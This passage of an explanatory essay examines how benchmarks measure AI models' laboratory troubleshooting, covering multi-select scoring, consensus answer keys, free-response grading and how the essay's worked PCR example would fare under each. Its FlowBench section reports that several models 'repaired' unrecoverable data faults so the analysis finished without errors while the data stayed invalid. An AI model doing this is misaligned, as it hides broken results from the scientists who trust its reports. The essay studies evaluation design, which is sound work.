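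Each edit corresponds to one misjudged statement, so the distance divided by the number of statements is the share that the test-taker got wrong. If test makers published this share next to the ordinary score, readers would not have to assume independence to estimate it.

Edit distance also has weaknesses. A test-taker who selects all four statements in the yeast item gets a distance of 1, the same as one who thought it through and missed only the dilution. Guessing at random gives an average distance of half the number of statements, so a distance of 2 is no better than guessing on an item with four statements but fairly good on one with ten. Edit distance also counts a missed cause and a false one equally, although a scientist may be able to fix an experiment with an incomplete list of causes but lose a week to a wrong one. All-or-nothing scoring ignores this difference too, but it gives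 no credit to the test-taker who selects all four statements in the yeast item.

### Guessing, elimination and recognition

A test-taker who can reject three of the four options in a single-select item has the answer without knowing anything about the fourth. In a multi-select item with five statements, rejecting three still leaves three possible answers (either of the remaining statements, or both), so the test-taker has to judge those two on the evidence.

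The multi-select format also removes most of the boost that a single-answer list gives to individual causes. In the earlier example, the annealing temperature gained so much because exactly one of the four listed causes had to be right. In a multi-select item, the test-taker can assume at most that one or more of the statements are true, so a weak explanation gains much less from being listed with weaker ones.

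The wording of a statement can still hint at whether it is correct. In the yeast item, statement 4 is only that a dilution "might" bring the band back, which is easier to accept than "will". An options-only score would reveal such hints here too.

A larger limitation is that the item still supplies every relevant statement. In the yeast item, statement 2 names the inhibitor and statement 4 names the remedy. A ten-statement item may even help more with generating causes than a four-option single-select item, because it mentions more possibilities. A high VCT score is therefore good evidence that a model can tell sound explanations from unsound ones in virology, but weaker evidence that it would have thought of the sound ones itself. The difference in guessing is large enough to change an expert baseline, as an older version of the test shows.

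### OpenAI's set of 350 questions

OpenAI reports a different expert baseline for virology troubleshooting. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes the models' safety tests, OpenAI used 350 questions from SecureBio in single-select form. All the models it tested, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the average human baseline of 40%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports results on 350 SecureBio questions with the same baseline, but describes the questions as multiple-choice.

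This set is an earlier version of the VCT. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, replaced it with the VCT, which it called an updated version of the same evaluation. The study used the multi-select format and reported an expert average of 22%. OpenAI made the change after outside reviewers commented on its methods. By June 2026, its system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 described the SecureBio questions as multi-select.

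The difference in format alone could produce a gap as large as the one between experts' scores of 40% on the older version and 22.1% on the newer one. Suppose an expert knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. On single-select items with five options, the score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 5, so a score of 40% means that k is 25%. With four options, k is 20%. On multi-select items with five statements, guessing adds very little, so a score of 22.1% also means that k is about 20%.

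Real experts don't always either know an answer or guess, so this calculation cannot establish that the two groups were equally good. The question sets also differ, and the experts may have worked under different conditions. The calculation does show why a model's score needs a baseline from the same format. A score of 44% would be twice the expert average on the VCT, but only slightly above the expert average on the older set.

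### Answer keys built on consensus

The VCT's answer keys also depend on judgement. SecureBio describes each one as the consensus of a few virologists on the right way to solve the problem. The score therefore measures how often a test-taker agrees with that consensus, which will usually be correct but could be wrong.

On this view, the experts' score of 22.1% means that individual virologists were worse than SecureBio had expected at identifying what their colleagues would agree on, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio suggests that expert consensus is strongly represented in the models' training data, and that their scores reflect "the wisdom of the crowd", the finding that the pooled judgement of many people is often more accurate than that of most individuals in the group.

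Pooling virologists' judgments could in principle account for scores as high as the models'. If five virologists each judged 74% of statements correctly, made independent mistakes and decided every statement by majority vote, the majority would be right on about 89% of statements. The group would get 54% of five-statement items right, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A group of three would get 40%. Real virologists have read the same textbooks and make some of the same mistakes, so a real group would gain less.

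OpenAI reports that pooling experts' answers also helped on another test, a multiple-choice set about practical laboratory knowledge that it made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The experts' most common answer was right on 80% of the questions, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Wallace and colleagues had a single model answer the same set many times and took its most common answer, but the score did not improve, probably because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, whereas different experts make different ones.

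These results make SecureBio's explanation plausible, but they don't show how the models reach their answers. A model could also agree with the consensus because it has reasoned correctly about the experiment and the consensus is right. The difference would show on items where the experts are wrong, since a model that only reproduces the consensus would get the mark and one that reasons correctly would lose it.

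SecureBio has observed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagree with the experts' answer key. It sees these cases as a reason to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

The yeast PCR shows how such a disagreement could arise. Suppose the item had a fifth statement: "A lower annealing temperature might bring the band back." Most reviewers would mark it false, because the positive control worked at the temperature the student used. But the student's yeast might belong to a different strain from the control, with slightly different DNA where the primers bind. The primers would then bind less firmly, and a lower temperature could help. A model that selected the statement for this reason would get zero for the whole item.

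All-or-nothing scoring increases the effect of errors in the answer key. If the key were wrong about a random 3% of statements, about 14% of five-statement items would contain at least one error. A test-taker who knew the truth about every statement would then score about 86%. This matters more as models improve, because errors in the key account for a growing share of the marks they lose.

Consistent disagreement doesn't prove that the models are right, because they learn from overlapping text and could all have picked up the same misconception. A new panel of experts could compare the reasons for both answers without knowing which came from a model, which would probably catch carelessly written answer keys. If the panel also disagreed, someone would have to do the experiment. For the yeast item, they would run the PCR again at a lower annealing temperature.

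## Ambiguous evidence and images of results

Repeating an experiment is the surest way to settle a disputed answer, but a test maker can avoid that work by dropping the question. The test then leaves out failures that experts disagree about, which may be the ones scientists need more help with.

### How a single answer key removes ambiguity

A question writer who wants one defensible answer starts by selecting the observations. The student with the empty PCR lane might have noted that the yeast grew slowly, the freezer door stood open over the weekend, the gel ran warm and a new box of tubes had arrived. A writer who knows that an inhibitor caused the failure will keep the ladder and the two controls and leave out the rest, so the test-taker never has to decide whether details such as the open freezer matter.

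The question writer also describes the observations in unambiguous words. The question calls a lane "empty", whereas a student at the bench might see a slight haze in an otherwise blank lane and have to decide whether it is DNA or uneven dye.

Reviewers then remove or rewrite cases on which sources or experts disagree. For LABBench2's questions about scientific literature, Laurent and colleagues told question writers to make sure no other source contradicted the answer, and had reviewers check this.

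All this makes the marking fair, but by deciding which observations matter, the writer has done a large part of the test-taker's work of weighing the evidence.

### Missing, conflicting and inconclusive evidence

Evidence can be ambiguous for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

Sometimes an observation is missing. If the student ran no positive control, for example, nobody knows whether the reagents worked until someone tests them. Language models seem to have particular trouble when information is scarce. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, found that models were good at naming a final diagnosis once the data were complete, but struggled at the open-ended start of a case. A typical single-select item resembles the final diagnosis stage.

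Observations can also conflict. Suppose the student divides one yeast sample between two tubes, and one gives a bright band while the other gives nothing. The band suggests that the DNA and the machine settings are fine, but the empty lane suggests a problem with them. The student may have made a pipetting mistake in one tube, or the sample may contain so few usable copies of the DNA that amplification depends on chance. Repeating the PCR in several tubes would help distinguish these explanations, because a pipetting mistake is unlikely to recur in most of them, whereas a shortage of copies would probably give another mixture of bands and empty lanes.

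In other cases the evidence is complete and consistent but fits several causes, as when both controls work and only the sample lane is empty. The cause could be a shortage of DNA or an inhibitor, and the student could repeat the same PCR ten times and get ten empty lanes without learning which. To find out, the student needs a check that would give a different result for each cause.

### When the best answer is a further check

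We can calculate the value of such a check. In the earlier example without a positive control, a degraded template had a probability of 0.30 and a high annealing temperature 0.15. Suppose for now that these are the only possible causes. The 2:1 ratio then gives them probabilities of 67% and 33%.

The student reruns the PCR with template that has worked before and changes nothing else. If the original template was the problem, the rerun should give a band with a probability of, say, 0.9, since something else could still go wrong. If the annealing temperature was the problem, the rerun will usually fail too, with only a 0.1 probability of a band.

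The student updates the ratio by multiplying each side by the probability of the observed result under that cause. The ratio becomes 18:1 (2 × 0.9 to 1 × 0.1) if a band appears and 2:9 (2 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9) if none does.

| | Degraded template | Annealing temperature too high |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 67% | 33% |
| Probability of a band under this cause | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After a band | 95% | 5% |
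| After no band | 18% | 82% |

A student who names the more likely cause will be right 67% of the time without running the check and 90% of the time after running it.

Other reruns would be less informative. Repeating the PCR unchanged would probably give another empty lane whichever cause was responsible. Replacing the template and lowering the temperature together would probably give a band in either case, so the experiment might work without showing why it had failed.

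The 82% figure also depends on having only two candidate causes. The earlier example included a wrong primer, an expired enzyme and missing magnesium, with a combined probability of 0.10. Good template would not fix any of these either. If a reaction with one of these faults also has a 0.1 probability of giving a band, an empty lane raises the probability that the annealing temperature is at fault to only about 53%, and the student needs another check.

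A single-select item that lists only causes doesn't let a test-taker answer "I would rerun it with good template". The writer can list checks instead, but the best check depends on the time and money each one takes as well as the probability of each cause. Running some of the extracted DNA on a gel, where degraded DNA appears as a smear, might take less time than a new PCR but would not test the annealing temperature. Two competent scientists could reasonably choose different checks, so asking for one can bring back the disagreement that the writer was trying to avoid.

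### Script concordance tests

Medical educators keep such disagreement in the test by using a format called the script concordance test, where "script" means a doctor's organised knowledge of a disease. The test presents a short case, a hypothesis and then a new piece of information. The test-taker rates how the new information changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, usually on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). *Does burnout affect clinical reasoning?*, which used such a test on trainee doctors, explains that the cases contain either too little information to solve the problem or ambiguous data. In *Script Concordance Tests*, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) describe the skill it measures as data interpretation, which is one step of clinical reasoning.

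The marker compares each answer with those of a panel of experts. In the usual method, the panel's most common answer earns 1 point, and other answers earn a fraction of a point in proportion to how many experts chose them. For the PCR, the hypothesis might be that the template is degraded, and the new information might be that another student's sample, extracted the same day with the same reagents, gave a normal band. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, an answer of −1 earns 1 point, 0 earns half a point, −2 earns a sixth of a point, and +1 or +2 earns nothing.

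McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, assembled 750 such questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training. The first version of the study tested four models, and the version in the journal *NEJM AI* tested ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the journal version, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

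The models scored much lower than they usually do on medical multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o beat o1-preview, even though o1-preview writes out long reasoning before it answers and does better on other medical benchmarks. McCoy and colleagues found that the models, especially those tuned for reasoning, chose the ends of the scale too often. They also changed their ratings when the new information should have made no difference. In the PCR example, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a change in the colour of the tubes as evidence about the template.

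Some of this may reflect how the models used the scale. A model that answers −2 in the PCR example loses five-sixths of the mark even though most of the panel agrees on the direction. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between moving a hypothesis the wrong way and moving it too far, although the first would do more harm in a laboratory.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took 194 cases from the notes of a hospital emergency department and revealed the evidence in stages. At each stage, the model rated how the new finding affected the competing diagnoses and ranked those diagnoses. The measure of agreement with the physicians penalises a reversal more heavily than a one-point difference, and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69.

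Extended reasoning did not help here either. GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 with and without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with it and changed its assessment far more often, giving 737 nonzero ratings compared with 418 without it. These models are newer than most of those McCoy and colleagues tested, so the pattern is not confined to early reasoning models.

When Mehandru and colleagues gave the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 a physician's explanation of each new finding, its accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 70.1% to 85.6%. The explanations contained no new facts about the patient. The researchers suggest that the models struggle partly because of how they use evidence, not only because of gaps in their medical knowledge. They acknowledge that an explanation may also help by drawing attention to the right diagnosis, much as a list of options does.

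The physicians also found the task hard. Two working independently gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. A test maker who dropped every rating on which they differed would have lost nearly half the material. *ER-Reason* kept the disputed ratings by having a third physician decide, but this still produces a single answer key and doesn't record that the experts disagreed. Keeping the full spread of answers requires a larger panel. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* notes that script concordance tests take time to create and score and need several specialists. A laboratory version would need a panel for each technique.

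Asking test-takers for probabilities might be an easier way to measure how they handle uncertainty. Suppose they state the probability that the template is at fault, and the penalty is the squared difference between this number and the truth (1 if the template was at fault, 0 if not). In the 2:1 case, someone who always answers 67% will average a penalty of 0.22, and someone who always answers 100% will average 0.33. On a single-select item, both would choose the degraded template and get the same mark.

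The difference would probably matter for ambiguous failures. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and were underconfident on easy ones. A test maker who removes ambiguous cases may therefore remove those in which a model's confidence is most misleading.

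### Questions without an answer and faults without a repair

When evidence is too poor to support any conclusion, the right response is to decline to draw one. The medical tests described earlier, in which researchers removed the correct option or the clinical context, measured whether models would decline when answering a question. Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs also measured whether models would stop when they had a task to finish.

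Kurjan and Cribbs's benchmark, *FlowBench* (2026), covers bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, so it involves no bench work. It separately scores several abilities, including planning an analysis, recovering when a step fails and interpreting the results. For the recovery tasks, they broke the analysis, for instance by cutting a data file short or supplying an empty one. When the missing data cannot be recovered, the only safe response is to stop and report the problem.

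Cribbs's *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* reports results for 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every model declined to answer questions about finished results when the evidence could not settle them. But many of them "repaired" faults that could not be fixed, making changes that let the software finish without an error message although the data were still invalid. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did this in 50% of cases, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 75% correct refusals and no unsafe repairs.

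These percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only about a dozen trials per model. The difference between 42% and 50% could then be a single trial, but the difference between 0% and 50% unsafe repairs is harder to attribute to chance.

Cribbs concludes that declining a question and halting a task are separate skills. The tasks may also encourage different behaviour, because a question about results invites a check of whether the evidence is good enough, while a broken analysis invites an attempt to get it running. If so, a model's record of declining unanswerable questions is poor evidence of how it will behave when asked to fix something.

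The same temptation arises in laboratory work. If a student's yeast sample contains no usable DNA, the sound advice is to repeat the extraction. A model could instead suggest adding ten more cycles to the PCR. This might well produce a band, because so many cycles can copy a trace of contaminating DNA, but the band would not be evidence about the student's yeast. A marker who checked only whether the advice would produce a band would count it as a successful repair.

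### What a caption has already decided

When a written question describes a gel, the test-taker gets the writer's interpretation of the image. The writer might call a sample lane empty when the photograph shows a faint smear or a small, blurred band near the far end. The smear could be degraded DNA, and the band could be primer dimer, a short product that forms when primers stick to each other. Primer dimer would suggest that the polymerase was working in that tube, which is evidence against a strong inhibitor. A writer who misses these features or considers them unimportant leaves out evidence that could change the diagnosis.

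Captions leave out even more when they describe micrographs, which are photographs taken through a microscope. "The cells look unhealthy" omits the shapes and textures that led the writer to think so, and any sign that the real problem was poor focus or staining. An image question, like most of those in the VCT, leaves this interpretation to the test-taker, but only if the test-taker needs the image to answer.

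### Language shortcuts in MicroVQA

In *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues found that models may not need an image to answer questions about it. Their benchmark has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Twelve biologists wrote the original questions and detailed answers, and spent 30 to 40 minutes on each. The questions cover understanding an image, explaining it and proposing an experiment. Some are close to troubleshooting, such as whether a feature is real or the result of a weak signal, or how to improve a stain that missed its target.

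The researchers first used the standard method of asking a language model to turn the written answers into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o then answered 93% of the questions correctly without seeing the images. Unlike the options-only tests described earlier, this test included the question text, but most of the questions were clearly meant to be answered by looking at the image. GPT-4o could rule out many wrong options from general knowledge of biology, or because they were vaguer than the right one. Burgess and colleagues suspect that other scientific benchmarks have the same problem, since good wrong options are hard to generate when the correct answer is long and the subject is specialised.

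Their remedy had two stages. First, a physician-scientist trained in writing medical exams led the manual conversion of 50 questions, which the team used to develop better instructions for the language model. The second stage used a program called RefineBot, in which one model answers a question and explains its reasoning. If it reasoned that a process described in one option doesn't occur inside a virus, for example, another model rewrites that option to describe a process that does. A third model checks that the question still has the same meaning, and the cycle repeats until the first model answers incorrectly or the program reaches its limit. The biologists then reviewed every question and corrected about 12% of them.

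Scores fell sharply between the two stages, from 81.6% to 52.8% for OpenAI's o1 and from 82.2% to 51.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More plausible wrong options would make even a purely written question harder, so the drop does not prove that the rewritten questions depend on the images. RefineBot also keeps rewriting a question until a particular model fails it, so that model's low scores are partly a result of the method. GPT-4o, which RefineBot used, lost the largest share of its accuracy, falling from slightly ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro to four points behind it. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge this bias and consider it modest.

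The mistakes are better evidence that the images matter. Three specialists studied 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, spending at least 45 minutes on each, and attributed half of the errors to misreading the image, 30% to gaps in knowledge and 13% to overgeneralisation. In one misread image, the model mistook stress granules (clumps of RNA and protein) for ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines). Ribosomes are smaller and more regular in shape, but they probably appeared far more often in the model's training data.

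On the final questions, human biologists scored 50.3%, slightly below o1, while random guessing would give 22%. Burgess and colleagues attribute the low human score to specialisation, since a biologist who knows one kind of image may struggle with another. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The shortcuts come from test design and could affect a newer benchmark just as easily.

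Most models did worst on "hypothesis generation", where o1 scored 50.2%, compared with 55.4% for understanding the image. But the multiple-choice version lists the explanations, so the score doesn't measure whether a model can generate them.

### Figure questions in LABBench2

LABBench2 avoids this problem by using open answers for its questions about figures. Laurent and colleagues wrote new questions and presented each figure in three ways. In *image* mode, the model receives the figure and the question. In *paper* mode, it receives the whole article and must find the right figure itself. In *retrieval* mode, it receives only the question and must also find the article. Each mode has 101 tasks. The writers had to make sure that the answer appeared only in the figure and not in the article's text.

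The modes use the same figures, so a difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of having to find the right figure. Accuracy fell from image mode to paper mode, and again from paper mode to retrieval mode. Laurent and colleagues call the models' ability to read a figure they are given impressive, but see a substantial gap when the models have to find it. A high score on a test that supplies the image may therefore overestimate how well a model would do with a whole folder of results.

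However, these questions are about reading published figures, not failed experiments. Burgess and colleagues point out that researchers select which images to publish. A gel in an article usually comes from a PCR that worked, and has labelled lanes and clear bands. A model could learn to read such gels well and still have trouble with the student's gel, where the lanes may be crooked, the background uneven and the labels in a notebook.

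### What an image question still supplies

An ordinary image question also removes several decisions that a scientist would have to make. Because someone chose the image, the test-taker can infer that it contains something relevant. The student with the empty lane might have photographs of three gels, a reading of the DNA concentration and the temperature log from the PCR machine. If the question includes only one of the gels, the test-taker doesn't have to consider whether the temperature log would be more useful. The wording can narrow the search further, since "Why is lane 4 empty?" directs attention away from a faint band in the negative control.

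The photograph depends on earlier choices. A microscope slide may hold thousands of cells, and the person at the microscope decides which few to photograph, at what magnification and in what focus. If they photographed the only healthy patch, even a skilled reader won't find the problem in the image. With a gel, the exposure time can determine whether a weak band is visible.

Test makers could leave some of these decisions to the test-taker by supplying every image and record from a failed experiment, including the irrelevant ones, as LABBench2's paper mode supplies the whole article. They could also let the test-taker request another view, such as a longer exposure of the gel or a different part of the slide. Someone would have to collect the extra images while the experiment was still on the bench, because few laboratories keep a full set of photographs of a failed PCR.

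## Free-response diagnosis and how it is graded

Removing the answer options from an existing multiple-choice test is a fairly easy way to make it open-ended. OpenAI did this with ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty protocols, so the same source questions now exist in both formats.

### ProtocolQA with and without options

Each ProtocolQA question is based on a common published protocol with a serious error added. It describes what happens when someone follows the altered protocol and asks how to fix it. A PCR question might raise the annealing temperature from 55 °C to 75 °C and state that the gel shows no band. The single-select version might offer four changes: lower the annealing temperature, double the amount of polymerase, lengthen the extension step, or load more product on the gel.

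Each of these options points to one line of the protocol, so the test-taker has only four lines to check. Without the options, any line could contain the error, and the test-taker has to know the normal values for all of them. The search is still narrower than at the bench, because the error is certain to be in the text.

OpenAI converted 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, which it considers harder and more realistic. It then gave them to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of hands-on laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus scored 54%. On the original multiple-choice test, PhD-level scientists had scored about 79%, and OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview had scored about 81%.

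Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this 37-point gap between the experts' scores. If every question had four options and the experts guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 79% would mean they knew 72% of the answers, which leaves 30 points of the gap unexplained.

The two tests differed in more than format. The 108 questions may be harder or easier than the full set. Different experts took each test, and they may have had different amounts of time or different reference material. A fairer comparison would randomly give half of one group of scientists the answer options.

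The conversion itself may also have lowered the scores. The correct option in a multiple-choice question only has to be better than the other options, but the answer key for a free-response question has to cover every good answer. In the PCR example, the student could also order longer primers that still bind at 75 °C. Test-takers could give this answer only in the free-response version, where a marker whose key reads "lower the annealing temperature" might reject it.

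OpenAI describes the errors in these protocols as "egregious", yet the median PhD scientist failed to fix more than half of them. The scientists may have lost some marks for sound answers that the key did not include. A test maker could check this by asking specialists who have not seen the key whether each rejected answer would have rescued the experiment.

### Model scores since 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models OpenAI compared on the free-response version, but all of them scored below both the median expert and the consensus. A reader who saw only the multiple-choice results would have concluded that models had already caught up with experts on these questions.

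The scores a year later are only slightly higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives 44.14% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives 41.36% for the company's new flagship model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biological questions, so it also reports that Astra would have scored 45.37% if every refusal were counted as correct. Excluding the refused questions, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give about 43%.

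All three of OpenAI's percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 324, which suggests that each model attempted each of the 108 questions three times. With so few questions, a score near 44% could shift by about nine points in either direction by chance on a new set of the same size. These results therefore can't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Astra at this task, or that either is better or worse than the median expert.

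Both 2026 documents compare the models only with a score of 54%, which they call the 80th-percentile expert score. The 2025 model card called it the consensus. A consensus pools the group's knowledge, so a very good scientist working alone could still score below it. If 54% is instead the 80th percentile, about four of the 19 scientists reached it alone. Under either description, the best current scores are near the middle of the expert group and below its strongest members.

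Astra does better on OpenAI's other troubleshooting tests. The table shows all four tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice. The threshold for each is a high expert score, and refusals count as correct answers in the last column.

| Test | Format | Expert threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Multi-select | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
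| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Single-select | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Free response | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Free response | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Whether models outscore experts therefore depends on the test, but not only on its format. TroubleshootingBench also requires written answers, and Astra scored well above the threshold on it. The benchmark's 156 questions come from protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online, so one might expect them to be harder for a model than ProtocolQA's questions, which use well-known published procedures.

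One possible explanation is that the 12 experts who took TroubleshootingBench struggled with unfamiliar protocols, which would lower the threshold. But Astra's score is also higher on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA. The answer keys may explain the difference, because TroubleshootingBench's key was written for short answers from the start, whereas ProtocolQA's began as a set of correct options. If so, the low scores on ProtocolQA partly reflect its conversion from multiple choice.

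Astra scores either 17 points below the threshold or 10 points above it on the single-select test, depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. On ProtocolQA, the counting method changes the score by only four points, so refusals can't explain why Astra does poorly there.

SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, reports far higher scores on a test with the same name. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives 87.0% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended and treats the result as a sign of broad scientific competence. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 79.6% for the next model. Neither entry gives the number of questions, the grading method or an expert baseline. Both scores are consistent with a 108-question test, with 94 and 86 correct answers, so SpaceXAI may have used the same questions as OpenAI.

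Even so, the scores are not comparable. SpaceXAI asks for the most important mistake in the protocol, while OpenAI asks how to fix the procedure. Someone can see that 75 °C is wrong for the annealing step without knowing the right temperature. The Grok models may also be better at troubleshooting. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the VCT, about ten points more than Astra, and the VCT doesn't need a model grader. But a ten-point lead on one test doesn't easily explain a lead of more than 40 points on another, so differences in the task or the grading probably matter too.

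### How a written answer gets a mark

Grading a written answer starts with a reference answer. For a converted multiple-choice question, this is usually the correct option. For the PCR example, it might be "Lower the annealing temperature to about 55 °C."

The test maker then decides what counts as agreement with the reference. "Anneal at 56 °C" should pass. "The annealing step is too hot" names the fault but gives no new temperature, and "optimise the cycling conditions" includes the right action but is too vague to be useful. A strict marker would reject the last two, and a lenient one might accept both. The test maker has to settle such cases in the marking instructions, or two markers will give different scores to the same model.

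The simplest instruction for a marker is to check whether the response means the same as the reference answer, which researchers call answer matching. The marker only has to compare two pieces of text, not solve the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, which reported the options-only result on a visual test mentioned earlier, argues for replacing multiple choice with this method. Answer matching suits questions with one short answer, like the annealing temperature, but is less suitable for a diagnosis with several parts, which needs a rubric.

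A model grader then receives the question, the reference answer or rubric, and the response, and returns a verdict. It needs instructions to ignore qualities such as confidence, length and polished wording, because a fluent answer can look more correct than a blunt one. This is especially important when the test compares models with people. A scientist might write "annealing temp too high, try 55", while a model writes three paragraphs, and the comparison is fair only if the grader ignores that difference in style and length.

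Finally, human specialists grade a sample of the same responses without seeing the model grader's verdicts, and the test maker compares the two. A single agreement rate can be misleading. If only 20% of the responses are correct, a grader that rejects everything will agree with the specialists 80% of the time. It is more informative to report two numbers: the share of correct answers that the grader accepts (a) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (b). If the true share of correct answers is t, the reported score is

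score = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Suppose a model answers 45% of the questions correctly, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The reported score is 43%, close to the true score because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the grader accepts 20% of the wrong answers instead, the reported score rises to 52%. On ProtocolQA, that difference would move a model from near the median expert's score almost to OpenAI's threshold.

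By the same formula, if Grok 4.5 had answered the same questions as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, then to produce the Grok results, SpaceXAI's grader would have had to accept more than three-quarters of the answers that OpenAI's grader rejects. Lenient grading alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. An easier task and a stronger model probably account for some of it.

The published checks on model graders in biology are encouraging but limited. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested 11 language models on answering knowledge questions and writing protocols for common laboratory techniques. A model grader scored the protocols with a rubric. In preliminary checks, it applied the rubric as well as human experts did, but Persaud and colleagues say that firm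 conclusions need a more rigorous study. The highest-scoring models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and a grader that grades their answers accurately may not do so for the longer answers of current models.

They also found it difficult to write a rubric that accounts properly for the order of steps. A rubric for a PCR protocol might give one point each for heating the DNA to separate the strands, letting the primers bind and extending them. A response that lists all three in the wrong order would get full marks, although the reaction would fail. The model grader could agree perfectly with a human expert and both would be wrong, because they use the same faulty rubric. Checking a grader against people therefore tests whether it follows the rubric, but not whether the rubric rewards good advice.

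OpenAI used a similar check for a set of long written answers about biology. It compared the verdicts of its grader, a version of o1-preview, with those of one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's feedback. This is a sensible way to improve a grader, but agreement measured on the responses used for the adjustments will look too high, so the final check needs new responses. It also needs more than one expert, to show how often experts agree with each other. If two specialists agree on only 85% of the answers, a grader that agrees with one of them 85% of the time is doing as well as a second specialist would.

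### The long-list problem

Free response also allows a test-taker to give more than one answer. In the earlier PCR example without a positive control, the most probable cause was a degraded template (0.30), followed by a high annealing temperature (0.15). The other three named causes had a combined probability of 0.10, with none above 0.05. A test-taker who names only the degraded template will be right in 30% of such cases, while one who names all five causes will include the true one in 55%.

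If the grader accepts any response that mentions the true cause, the second test-taker scores nearly twice as high as the first, although both know the same things about PCR and rank the causes in the same order. This grading rewards models that write long answers and could put a terse human expert at a disadvantage.

OpenAI has measured a related effect in medicine. Its HealthBench test uses a rubric to grade responses to health conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that longer responses have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so it adjusts scores for length. A 2,000-character response keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 0.20 to 3.92 points out of 100, depending on the version of the test. On the version for health professionals, GPT-5.6 Sol's responses averaged 2,894 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0.

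A length adjustment is easy to apply but imprecise. An answer can lose as many points for carefully explaining how to run a check as for listing four irrelevant causes, while a short wrong answer gets a small bonus. For troubleshooting, it would be better to adjust for the number of causes listed than for the number of characters.

Test makers can do this by limiting the number of answers, and in the strictest case accepting only the first. They can also ask for a ranked list and give less credit for a correct answer lower down, for example by dividing the credit by the rank, or they can subtract marks for each wrong cause. The table shows how many marks a test-taker would get on average for 100 cases like the PCR failure, with one mark for the true cause.

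| Rule | Names the template only | Names template and annealing temperature | Names all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention counts | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Only the first answer counts | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Credit divided by rank | 30 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 off for each wrong cause | 23 | 29.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 off for each wrong cause | 12.5 | 6.3 | −56.3 |

Accepting only the first answer removes the advantage of a long list, but it gives no credit for a correct cause listed later. A student would rather have advice that mentions the annealing temperature second than advice that omits it. Dividing the credit by the correct cause's rank rewards such answers and greatly reduces the advantage of a long list, but adding another cause to the end of the list still never lowers the score.

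If graders deduct a penalty of c marks for each wrong cause, naming a cause raises the expected score only if its probability is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 0.1, this threshold is about 9%, so the best response names only the template and the annealing temperature. With a penalty of 0.25, the threshold is 20%, and the best response names only the template.

The penalty for a wrong suggestion should depend on how much harm it would do at the bench. Adding fresh magnesium solution takes a few minutes, so suggesting it unnecessarily does little harm. Advice to order new primers could delay the work by several days, and advice to throw away the only remaining sample could end the project. A rubric can set a separate penalty for each, whereas a general rule about list length penalizes all wrong advice equally.

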